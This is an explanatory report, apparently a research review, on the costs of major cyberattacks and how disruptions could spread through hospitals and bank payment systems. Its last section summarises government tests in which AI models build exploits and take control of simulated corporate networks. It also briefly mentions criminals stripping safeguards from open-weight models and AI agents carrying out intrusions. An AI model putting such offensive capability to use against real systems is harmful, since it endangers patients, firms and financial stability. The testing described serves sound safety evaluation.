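Four times the six companies' reported losses would be about $9 billion, which makes the White House figure look plausible. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the six are only part of the study's sample and lost profit is a different measure from repair costs. The study also measured only how customers did relative to other companies. If a competitor filled orders that a customer could not, the economy lost less than the customer did.

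### Five weeks without production

Britain's most expensive known cyberattack hit Jaguar Land Rover, the country's largest car maker, in late August 2025. The company shut down its own computers to contain the damage, and its British factories stood idle for five weeks from 1 September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit that the insurance industry set up to grade cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, mostly suppliers and dealers, and placed the attack in the third of its five categories of severity.

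The centre adds up six kinds of cost, including lost business, the response to the attack, rebuilding computer systems and interruptions at suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. It assumed that JLR lost about £108 million for each week without production and that rebuilding its systems would cost between £50 million and £150 million, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. Five idle weeks and the rebuilding therefore make up only about a third of the £1.9 billion. Most of the rest comes from the slow restart and losses at other companies, which are harder to observe.

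The centre warned that its estimate depended on when production recovered, and it expected a full recovery in January 2026. JLR said in mid-November 2025 that manufacturing was back to normal, according to The Record's *Cyberattack leaves Jaguar Land Rover short of £680 million*. The central figure may therefore be somewhat high, unless suppliers took longer to recover than JLR did.

JLR's accounts do not show the full cost of the attack. For the quarter to September, The Record gives a loss of £485 million, or about £680 million including the cost of responding to the attack. The figure in the title of Bloomberg Law's *Jaguar Land Rover Slumps to £559 Million Loss on Cyberattack* (2025) is the loss after tax for the same quarter. Over the full year, JLR's profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but LBC's *Jaguar Land Rover sales continue recovery after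 cyber attack* lists American tariffs, a difficult Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models among the other causes.

The attack disrupted payments to suppliers as well as orders. JLR could not process invoices normally, and on 25 September it announced that it had restored enough capacity to start clearing a backlog of supplier payments, according to Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). By then suppliers had gone almost four weeks without normal orders. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* (2026) reports that the government offered a £1.5 billion loan guarantee because the disruption had begun to spread through the supply chain. Like the credit lines in the NotPetya study, the guarantee depended on a lender that was itself unharmed.

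### Harm to patients

Attackers can disrupt hospitals without breaking into the hospitals' own systems. In February 2024 criminals locked the systems of Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth that handles about 15 billion medical transactions a year. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance cover, and many hospitals and doctors could not send bills or receive payment for weeks. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, their trade body, 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in approval for treatment, and 94 per cent reported a financial effect. The hospitals were asking for government relief at the time, and the survey did not measure deaths or injuries.

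UnitedHealth put its own cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion and lent about $9 billion to care providers that had lost their income. Its chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used a stolen login for a remote-access service without two-factor authentication. So an ordinary weakness was enough to interrupt care across the country, because so many providers relied on one company to get paid. (Losses that spread through payments between banks are a separate problem, which financial models try to estimate.)

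In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Laboratories could no longer match donated blood to patients in the usual way, so hospitals used type O blood, which is safe for almost everyone. This contributed to a national shortage. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reports that the two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Recovery took about four months. Synnovis put its own costs at more than £32 million, according to Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack*.

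One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital's investigation found that several factors contributed, including a long wait for a blood test caused by the attack. According to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025), this was the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a death. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) cites a Health Service Journal count of 170 cases in which care suffered, including one of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm.

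Case investigations find few deaths, partly because a delayed test is seldom the only reason a sick person dies. A statistical comparison can detect deaths that no one attributes to an attack. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), which describes the design in detail, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

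Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away, so the patients who arrive during an attack differ from those who came before. The researchers therefore studied patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, and compared them with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked. They attribute to the attack only the amount by which the gap between the two groups was wider at the attacked hospitals.

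The attack raised the death rate among these patients by an estimated 1.27 percentage points, or about 34 per cent of the sample average of 3.74 per cent. A second comparison, with hospitals that would suffer an attack at least five weeks later, gave an increase of 1.40 points, or about 38 per cent of an average of 3.64 per cent. These estimates amount to about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients.

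The estimates are uncertain, with a margin of error on the lower one running from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. They fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, when Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, although the 1.15 was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The earlier draft found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the extra deaths may have been people who would otherwise have died soon after going home. It also had smaller estimates of deaths in hospital.

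The total is small compared with deaths from other causes in hospitals. Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health providers, reports that an earlier version of the study estimated that 42 to 67 Medicare patients were killed between 2016 and 2021. That estimate leaves out younger patients and those whose Medicare cover comes through private insurers.

Nearby hospitals have limited the harm from ransomware attacks on hospitals. The number of patients at an attacked hospital fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and the published study found no increase in deaths at those hospitals. Attacks can still put nearby hospitals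 under strain. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) cites an attack on four facilities after which emergency visits nearby rose by 15 per cent.

### Power cuts and a faulty update

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of systems at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. They also wiped computers and disabled equipment that the companies used to control substations remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand, and the companies ran with reduced automation for months afterwards.

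On 17 December 2016 another attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. This time malicious software operated the switches by itself. Dragos, an American industrial security company, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had probably also tried to disable devices that protect the equipment from dangerous currents. If that had worked, engineers restoring the supply by hand might have damaged the equipment. That part of the attack failed, so the attackers probably intended more harm than they caused.

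A faulty CrowdStrike update on 19 July 2024 accidentally disabled more machines in a day than any cyberattack or other software failure. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by the time CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but it included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff often had to repair each machine in person. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million.

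A malicious update to a product like CrowdStrike's could reach as many machines as the faulty update did, and could also destroy their data. An attacker would first have to get past the supplier's security, as the NotPetya attackers did at a much smaller firm. CrowdStrike also knew at once which update had caused the crashes and had every reason to help, whereas the victims of an attack may need days to work out what happened. The accident is therefore good evidence of how many machines an attack through the same product could reach, but weaker evidence of how much it would cost.

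### How the loss figures were made

The published figures count different things, so they cannot simply be ranked.

| Event | Figure | Method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, worldwide | $10 billion | White House assessment | No public breakdown |
| NotPetya, six companies | $2.3 billion | Company reports | Customers and other victims |
| NotPetya, customers | Fourfold amplification of lost profits | Statistical comparison with similar firms | Gains at competitors |
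| Jaguar Land Rover | £1.9 billion | Model of lost output and supplier losses | Depends on assumed recovery |
| Change Healthcare | $3.1 billion | Owner's accounts | Losses at hospitals and pharmacies |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Insurance company's model | Smaller and most foreign companies |

A company's accounts are usually the most reliable source for its own losses, because auditors check them and executives can face penalties for misleading investors. But they exclude losses to its customers and suppliers. They also combine the effects of the attack with everything else that affected the company in the same period, as JLR's annual results show.

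Modellers can estimate losses within weeks and include those of other companies, but the result depends on their assumptions. The top of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's range for JLR is only about 30 per cent above the bottom. Its range for the attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op earlier in 2025 was £270 million to £440 million, according to Insurance Times (2025), a difference of over 60 per cent. Both ranges reflect uncertainty within the model. The centre said that the JLR figure could be higher if the attack had significantly damaged the systems that run the factories.

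The CrowdStrike figure comes from Parametrix, which insures against technology failures. It covers the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix expected insurance to pay for only 10 to 20 per cent of it, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses worldwide at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion. Reported losses from the same accident can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether they include uninsured losses.

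Statistical comparisons between victims and unaffected organizations can separate the effect of an attack from that of tariffs, pandemics and other events that affect everyone. They need many similar victims and years of data, so none exists yet for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. Unaffected organizations also become harder to find as attacks spread further.

### What kept the damage down

Most victims could rebuild their systems. After NotPetya, Maersk replaced tens of thousands of computers and servers within about two weeks, though its recovery depended partly on luck. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, the attack had destroyed every copy of the data that organised Maersk's network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had already taken the machine offline. FedEx's European delivery business, TNT, took longer to recover and was still processing parcels by hand a month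 after the attack.

Working by hand limited many of the losses. Maersk's chairman at the time, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff had kept about 80 per cent of shipments moving while the company's systems were down. Ukraine's engineers could operate their substations by hand, partly because the grid still had the equipment and crews to do so. An operator that has automated everything and lost those skills would probably take longer to recover.

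Attackers have also held back. In 2020 Russian spies put a tampered update into software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The US government found that the spies then went further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The spies wanted secrets, and wrecking thousands of networks would have revealed their presence. Criminals sometimes retreat when lives are at stake. The group that attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 handed over the decryption key without payment, although the service still needed months to recover. But Qilin, the gang behind the Synnovis attack, told the BBC that it was sorry for the harm but not to blame, and the London hospitals spent months without normal services.

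Luck has limited losses more than once. WannaCry slowed down because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in its code, not knowing that this would switch the program off.

### What AI could change

NotPetya spread within hours without AI, so AI is unlikely to make such programs spread much faster, but it could shorten the preparation. The NotPetya attackers relied on an exploit that the NSA had developed and lost, and few other groups could have built anything comparable. Mythos Preview's cheap Windows exploits suggest that such tools could become much more common. AI agents could also do the work inside each victim's network, as they did in the ransom case that David Kennedy described, so one group could attack many organisations at once.

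More attackers would probably mean more who lack restraint or cannot control what they release. NotPetya's makers were professionals, yet according to the British and American governments, they infected companies in their own country. A less careful group might not have limited a similar program at all.

Losses depend most on how many victims are hit at once, because nearly everything that reduced past losses relied on someone else being unharmed. Patients went to the next hospital, customers found another supplier, and banks or governments lent money. Hospital data illustrate how many more attacks it would take to exhaust this help. From 2016 to 2021, about 12 attacks a year hit American hospitals, each disrupting care for up to three weeks, so on average fewer than one was under way at a time. If ten times as many struck at random across the country's 306 hospital regions, about seven would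 be under way at once, with less than a one-in-ten chance that any two were in the same region. With a hundred times as many, about 70 would be under way at once, and roughly eight pairs would share a region.

On these numbers, deaths would rise roughly in proportion to a moderate increase in unrelated attacks, as long as neighbouring hospitals could still take the overflow. Far fewer attacks could overwhelm that capacity if they exploited a single flaw in a product that most hospitals use, because neighbouring hospitals would fail together. The CrowdStrike accident disabled machines at many hospitals on the same morning. Staff could start repairs that day, but after an attack they might first have to make sure that the intruders had gone.

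AI could also speed up recovery, for example by rebuilding systems or finding out how attackers got in. Past events offer little evidence on this, because the slowest steps were often physical, such as visiting each machine, or required people to check that a system was safe to use again.

### Why the record cannot give the odds

Much worse events have been too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting past ones. Suppose that no cyberattack has cost $100 billion in the last 20 years. If such attacks happened at random at a constant rate, a yearly chance of one in seven would still leave about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 years. A yearly chance of one in a thousand would also be consistent with seeing none.

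Losses from smaller events are little help in estimating how often much larger ones will happen. Suppose that events costing $10 billion or more happen about once a decade, a rough estimate based on NotPetya alone. If events ten times as large are ten times rarer, an event costing $100 billion or more happens once a century. If they are only three times rarer, it happens once every 30 years, and if they are a hundred times rarer, once every thousand years. One or two very large events are too few to show which of these rates is right.

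The count of smaller events is also incomplete. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports 374 ransomware attacks on American health providers from 2016 to 2021, and the yearly number rose from 43 to 91. Neprash and her colleagues noted that the true number is higher because some attacks don't have to be reported. Victims disclose large losses more reliably, but failed attempts, like the one to damage equipment in Kyiv, usually become known only if someone analyses the malicious software.

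More data of the same kind would not fully solve the problem, because the rate is probably changing. If AI makes reliable exploits common, estimates of the danger based on earlier years will be too low unless patching and recovery improve as quickly.

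## Estimates of a financial crisis caused by a cyberattack

No cyberattack is known to have caused a financial crisis. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote in April 2024 that cyber incidents had "thus far not been systemic". Economists therefore either simulate an attack using real payment data or study how far a smaller disruption spread.

American banks pay each other large sums through Fedwire, a system that belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each bank has an account there, and the balance is called its reserves. Banks count on incoming payments to cover their outgoing ones, so a cyberattack could turn into a crisis in five steps:

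1. Hackers disable a bank, or a company that handles payments for many banks, so that it cannot send money. Other banks may still be able to pay it, and the cash piles up there.
2. Banks that were expecting its payments run short of reserves.
3. These banks borrow, use up spare cash or hold back their own payments, which can leave still more banks short.
4. Depositors and lenders who can't tell which banks are damaged withdraw their money.
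5. Banks sell assets at a loss to raise cash and lend less, so companies and households lose credit.

A central bank can lend to banks that run short of cash, so a shortage need not cause a run. Damaged records are harder to deal with. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) point out in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that if an attack corrupts data such as account balances, legal uncertainty could greatly delay recovery.

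### A large bank that stops paying

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used actual Fedwire payment records to simulate a day on which one of the five most active banks received money but sent none. Suppose another bank starts the day with $10 billion, sends $24 billion and normally receives $25 billion, so it usually ends the day with $11 billion. If $5 billion of what it receives normally comes from the attacked bank, it would end with $6 billion instead. The researchers counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day far enough below their usual level.

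On average, about 6 per cent of banks became impaired. Many were very large, because the biggest banks make such large payments to each other, and together the impaired banks held 38 per cent of all bank assets outside the attacked bank. The 38 per cent estimate became 31 per cent of the network in the published version (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022, *Journal of Financial Economics*). The other results below come from the 2021 draft, and some may have changed too.

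If the bank stayed offline, the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. The Federal Reserve might have to lend about that much cash, which was roughly a fifth of its balance sheet at the time. In a scenario that disabled all the clients of a technology supplier serving several large and medium-sized banks, the impaired banks held 60 per cent of assets on average. On 9 per cent of days, some group of American banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could together impair at least one of the largest institutions. Adding the US branches of foreign banks of that size raised the share to 72 per cent of days.

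Attackers can also choose when to strike. Attacks on the worst days of the year for the payment system would do about 11 per cent more damage than attacks on a typical day, and an attacker who knew the worst date for a particular bank could do 38 per cent more damage than one who did not. For this reason, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) argue against treating cyberattacks like severe weather, whose timing does not depend on how weak banks are.

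The researchers then let the other banks hoard cash by withholding payments. This raised the number and size of impaired banks by only about 1 per cent, but the withheld payments approached the value of a day's American output. In the published study, forgone payments could exceed 2.5 times a day's output. Neither figure measures what the economy would lose, because a late payment is not lost output.

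An impaired bank has less cash than usual, but it has not failed and may still be able to pay everyone. In a more severe calculation, the draft assumes that missing payments turn into disputes and the money never arrives. A bank hit harder than 95 per cent of the others affected would then lose 37 per cent of its tier-1 capital, its main cushion against losses. The basic scenario assumes that the attacked bank cannot send payments by any other route and that other banks do nothing about the resulting cash shortage.

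### A real attack on a shared provider

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) uses confidential payment records to study a multiday cyberattack on a large technology company that handled core services for banks. The paper does not name the company or give the date of the attack. When the company discovered the attack, it took its own systems offline, and some of its client banks lost their usual way of sending Fedwire payments.

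On the first and worst day, these banks sent 33 per cent fewer payments than banks that did not depend on the company, and 46 per cent less by value. Yet the attack disrupted only 0.32 per cent of all Fedwire payments that day. Ten banks account for 60 per cent of Fedwire payments, and the largest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly, so the company's clients sent a small share of the total.

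The clients also switched to slower manual payment methods, which required staff to have prior authorisation and prove their identity. Without this switch, the attack would have disrupted about 0.7 per cent of payments. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, which raised the value of the payments that clients sent on the first day by 6 per cent. On the last day, the company restored service to many clients, which cut the number of disrupted payments by 62 per cent.

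The shortage still reached banks that had never used the company. The more they normally received from its clients, the more their incoming payments fell. Smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency facility, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on their own reserves. They sent more of their payments in the evening, which largely kept the shortage from spreading further. In the *Journal of Finance*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) again conclude that contingency plans cut the initial effect by more than half.

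The real attack suggests that the New York model is too pessimistic about the first day, because banks with a fallback can still send a good part of their payments. However, the clients were not among the very large banks that dominate Fedwire. Staff at one of the five most active banks might be unable to enter enough payments by hand. Manual entry would also help little if the attackers had altered the bank's records, because staff would not know whom to pay.

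### How much of the path has evidence

Neither study estimates how far lending would fall. In the usual theory of bank runs, depositors rush to withdraw because a bank pays those who come first and then runs out of cash. Eisenbach and colleagues note that a bank with disabled systems may be unable to pay anyone, so depositors have less reason to hurry. Uncertainty about the attack could still cause runs on unaffected parts of the bank. Customers of healthy banks might also withdraw money if they heard that their bank shared a supplier with the attacked bank.

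| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A bank or provider cannot send payments | Observed for one provider's clients; assumed for a top-five bank |
| Other banks run short of cash | Observed on a small scale; modelled for a large bank |
| Banks hold back their own payments | Modelled; in the real attack, banks mostly borrowed and paid late |
| Depositors and lenders withdraw | Assumed, from the theory of ordinary bank runs |
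| Lending shrinks | Assumed, from the theory of ordinary bank runs |

In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China temporarily disrupted trading in US government debt, according to Barbosa and colleagues. The attack is further evidence about the early steps, and it also ended without a wider crisis.

### What a large attack might cost

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies developed a scenario in which an attack on a major payment system stops businesses around the world from operating normally and consumers lose confidence, but there is no bank run. Lloyd's (2023) estimated the loss of world output at $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of three versions that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The United States would lose the most, $1.1 trillion.

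Lloyd's gave the three versions probabilities of 3.32, 0.50 and 0.12 per cent, a total of 3.94 per cent. Multiplying the total by $3.5 trillion gives an expected loss of about $138 billion, which Lloyd's rounds to $140 billion. More than half of the expected loss comes from the mildest version.

The expected yearly loss is unclear because Lloyd's described its probabilities in two inconsistent ways. It described them as the chance of the event "in the next five years", which gives an expected loss of about $28 billion a year. But it also labelled the 3.32 per cent probability as a one-in-30-year event, which would make it the chance in a single year. The expected loss would then be $140 billion a year, and the chance of at least one such attack in five years would be about 18 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

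Both figures are well below the $500 billion a year that Anthropic suggested for ordinary cybercrime. But the average is a poor measure of the danger, because the whole loss would come at once. If the $3.5 trillion were lost in a single year, it would be about 3 per cent of world output.

Lloyd's has a financial interest in the subject, since its market handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber-insurance premiums, but it does not exaggerate the likelihood of the scenario. Its report *Counting the economic cost* calls the scenario extreme and explains that most payment companies run their own software, with few components in common, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could affect the whole system. Lloyd's also expects a full recovery by the third year and acknowledges that the probability is difficult to model because there are few precedents.

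The expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, so if AI doubled the chance of such an attack, the expected loss would rise from $28 billion a year to $56 billion. The Lloyd's probabilities date from 2023, before AI models could carry out much of an intrusion by themselves, and do not include an estimate of AI's effect on the chance of an attack.

Barbosa and colleagues used company-reported losses from more than 170,000 incidents at about 90,000 companies, with a typical direct loss of around $0.5 million. They fitted a statistical curve designed for extreme values to study the rare large losses. The largest loss expected in most years more than doubled after 2017, to $141 million in 2021, or about half of an average firm's operating income, according to Mexico Business News' *The IMF Warns of A Systemic Shock to the Financial Sector*. More extreme losses more than quadrupled over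 the same period, to $2.5 billion, according to the IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024).

The world's financial firms reported about $2.5 billion in direct losses from cyber incidents between 2020 and early 2024, and a single extreme loss would be about as large. A loss of that size could bankrupt a medium-sized bank, but JPMorgan Chase, which spends about $15 billion a year on technology, could absorb it. The IMF's figures are therefore useful for judging whether one firm could fail, but they contain little about whether the failure would spread, as it must to cause a crisis. They also leave out most indirect costs. Published estimates of the total direct and indirect costs of cyber incidents range from 1 to 10 per cent of world output, which is too wide to be of much use.

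### What financial authorities expect AI to change

Authorities mostly describe the same path from cyberattack to financial crisis as before, but they expect AI to make the initial attack easier and to let attackers hit many firms at once. In *When machines attack*, Jeffery Yong (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls the latest models a "game changer" because they reduce the expertise, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires. He adds that they help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents.

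Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In a letter to G20 finance ministers dated 28 August 2026, he wrote that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and that this could undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few providers. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, also quotes his call for firms to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, after a serious attack. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that he asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at the same time.

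Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, took the phrase "most immediate concern" to mean that Bailey had ranked cyber risk above every other danger. In the FSB (2026) press release, the phrase directly follows a sentence about the abilities of frontier models, which comes after separate warnings about government debt, borrowing by investors and high share prices. It probably means only that cyber risk is the most immediate of the concerns that frontier AI raises.

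Preparing to recover from cyberattacks may compete with trying to keep attackers out. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026) describes a trade-off between protection (the chance of stopping an attack) and resilience. The model is theoretical, but it bears on how banks should divide their security spending if regulators now expect more attacks to succeed.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, issued a warning about frontier AI models on 7 July 2026. It expects the models to strengthen cyber defence eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). According to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, the board's reasons include falling costs for attackers and rising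 costs for defenders, unequal resources among financial firms, and the EU's dependence on foreign AI companies. In its accompanying report, the ESRB (2026) also worried about "the collapse of defensive time buffers", because banks must install fixes urgently without causing outages.

On the same day, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the heads of the banks they oversee to make repairs faster, monitor systems more closely and protect systems connected to the internet first. Euro-area banks had no access to some of the most capable restricted models at the time, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Their security teams therefore could not test some of the models they had to prepare for.

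The ECB's Financial Stability Review of 16 November describes the disadvantages banks face in defending themselves, according to a Serbian report, Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija ubrzava sajber napade*. The most advanced models are expensive and slow down the systems they run in, and banks have to follow strict rules before changing anything. Attackers can download cheap open-weight Chinese models and remove the safeguards. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said in a speech the same day that this could tip the balance towards attackers "at least in the short run" (Bentzien, *Vujcic*). In early December Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, warned that AI was increasing the risk of complex attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026).

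These warnings are not independent. Bailey leads both the FSB and the Bank of England, the ECB's president chairs the ESRB, and the governor of the Riksbank sits on its board. The institutions have also been reacting to the same few events, such as the release of Mythos Preview and the hacking of Hugging Face. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five separate investigations would be, although supervisors see confidential reports from banks that outside researchers cannot.

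### The record at European banks

Some of those reports exist because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms since January 2025 to tell the authorities about serious computer incidents. By the end of September 2026, firms had sent in nearly 5,500 reports, more than 4,000 of them from banks, according to Dagens PS. That is about 190 a month from banks alone. The total covers every cause, including faulty updates and power failures, so it does not show how many incidents were cyberattacks or how many of those used AI.

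The ECB's analysis of major incidents at euro-area banks over the same months is more informative about causes. Malicious acts made up a relatively small share, and most had little effect, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Failures at outside suppliers caused more trouble than hackers, but the suppliers' share is unclear. CNA gives about one-fifth and Income Magazine's *BCE* gives one-third, though both cite the same Reuters report.

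Banks have had many incidents without a crisis, which is evidence that they can cope with ordinary failures. If the 4,000 bank reports had described separate events, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a crisis, the chance of no crisis would have been about 2 per cent. The true chance per incident is therefore probably lower than one in a thousand. But these incidents are a weaker guide to attacks meant to cause damage, because the attacker can choose the supplier, the date and the records to destroy. The reports also end less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to it, so they contain little information about what would happen if many attackers had a comparable model.

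Banks' finances are more reassuring. The ECB considers euro-area banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks because they have solid capital and ample cash, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Ample cash helps because, in the attack Kotidis and Schreft studied, only the very largest banks could cover the shortage from their own reserves, and the others had to borrow. Investment funds and other financial firms outside banking have weaker safeguards, so trouble might spread more easily among them.

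Dependence on a few suppliers is the harder problem to fix. The ECB acknowledges that large providers can make banks safer, because they often have privileged access to the most capable AI models and the staff to use them. A bank that moves to such a provider may suffer fewer breaches, but a successful attack on the provider would hit many banks at once. Kotidis and Schreft add that a bank has less reason to check a supplier's security when switching suppliers would be expensive and when it can leave the checking to the supplier's other clients.

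The ECB also wants banks to tell customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case a bank goes offline. This could calm people who would otherwise be unable to buy food or fuel, but only if they withdraw the money before an attack. If millions tried to withdraw cash afterwards, they would cause the run that the advice is meant to prevent.

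## Controlled tests of what AI models can do in attack and defence

Financial authorities expect AI to make the early stages of an attack easier. Researchers can test this by giving a model a practice target and counting how often it succeeds. Many of the most detailed public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has measured models' hacking skills since 2023.

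### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag exercise, a self-contained puzzle in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle tests one or two skills, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded beginner to an expert with at least ten years in the field. In 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginners' puzzles, and no model solved an expert one before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

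Hacking puzzles leave out most of a real intrusion. In April 2025 the security-training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, about as well as 403 human teams did. Humans did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The figures come from Hack The Box itself. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists other weaknesses of the puzzles, including that they are unrealistic and have no defenders watching for intruders.

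Other tests give the model a known flaw and measure how far it gets towards a working exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It records each milestone that a model reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code it chooses on the target, the most serious outcome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the most capable models reached that last milestone on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

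By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. If that is right, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It also covers only one product, and the flaws it tests are public, so a model may have learned about some of them in training. The Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, in which Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 21 patches, measure much the same skill on a different product.

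A cyber range tests whether a model can combine separate skills. The model has to explore a simulated network, decide what to do next and recover from mistakes, often over many hours.

### AISI's ranges in 2026

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack, from a first look around to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

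By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement from 3 in 10 could easily be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around the computers that control physical machinery, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones too, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

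These networks were easy targets because AISI had planted weaknesses along a route through them, nobody was defending them, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that an intruder had already entered.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, called "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its corporate, management and research systems are separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. AISI did not plant an attack route through the network. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the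 research systems, and they had to work out how to do it.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the median time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

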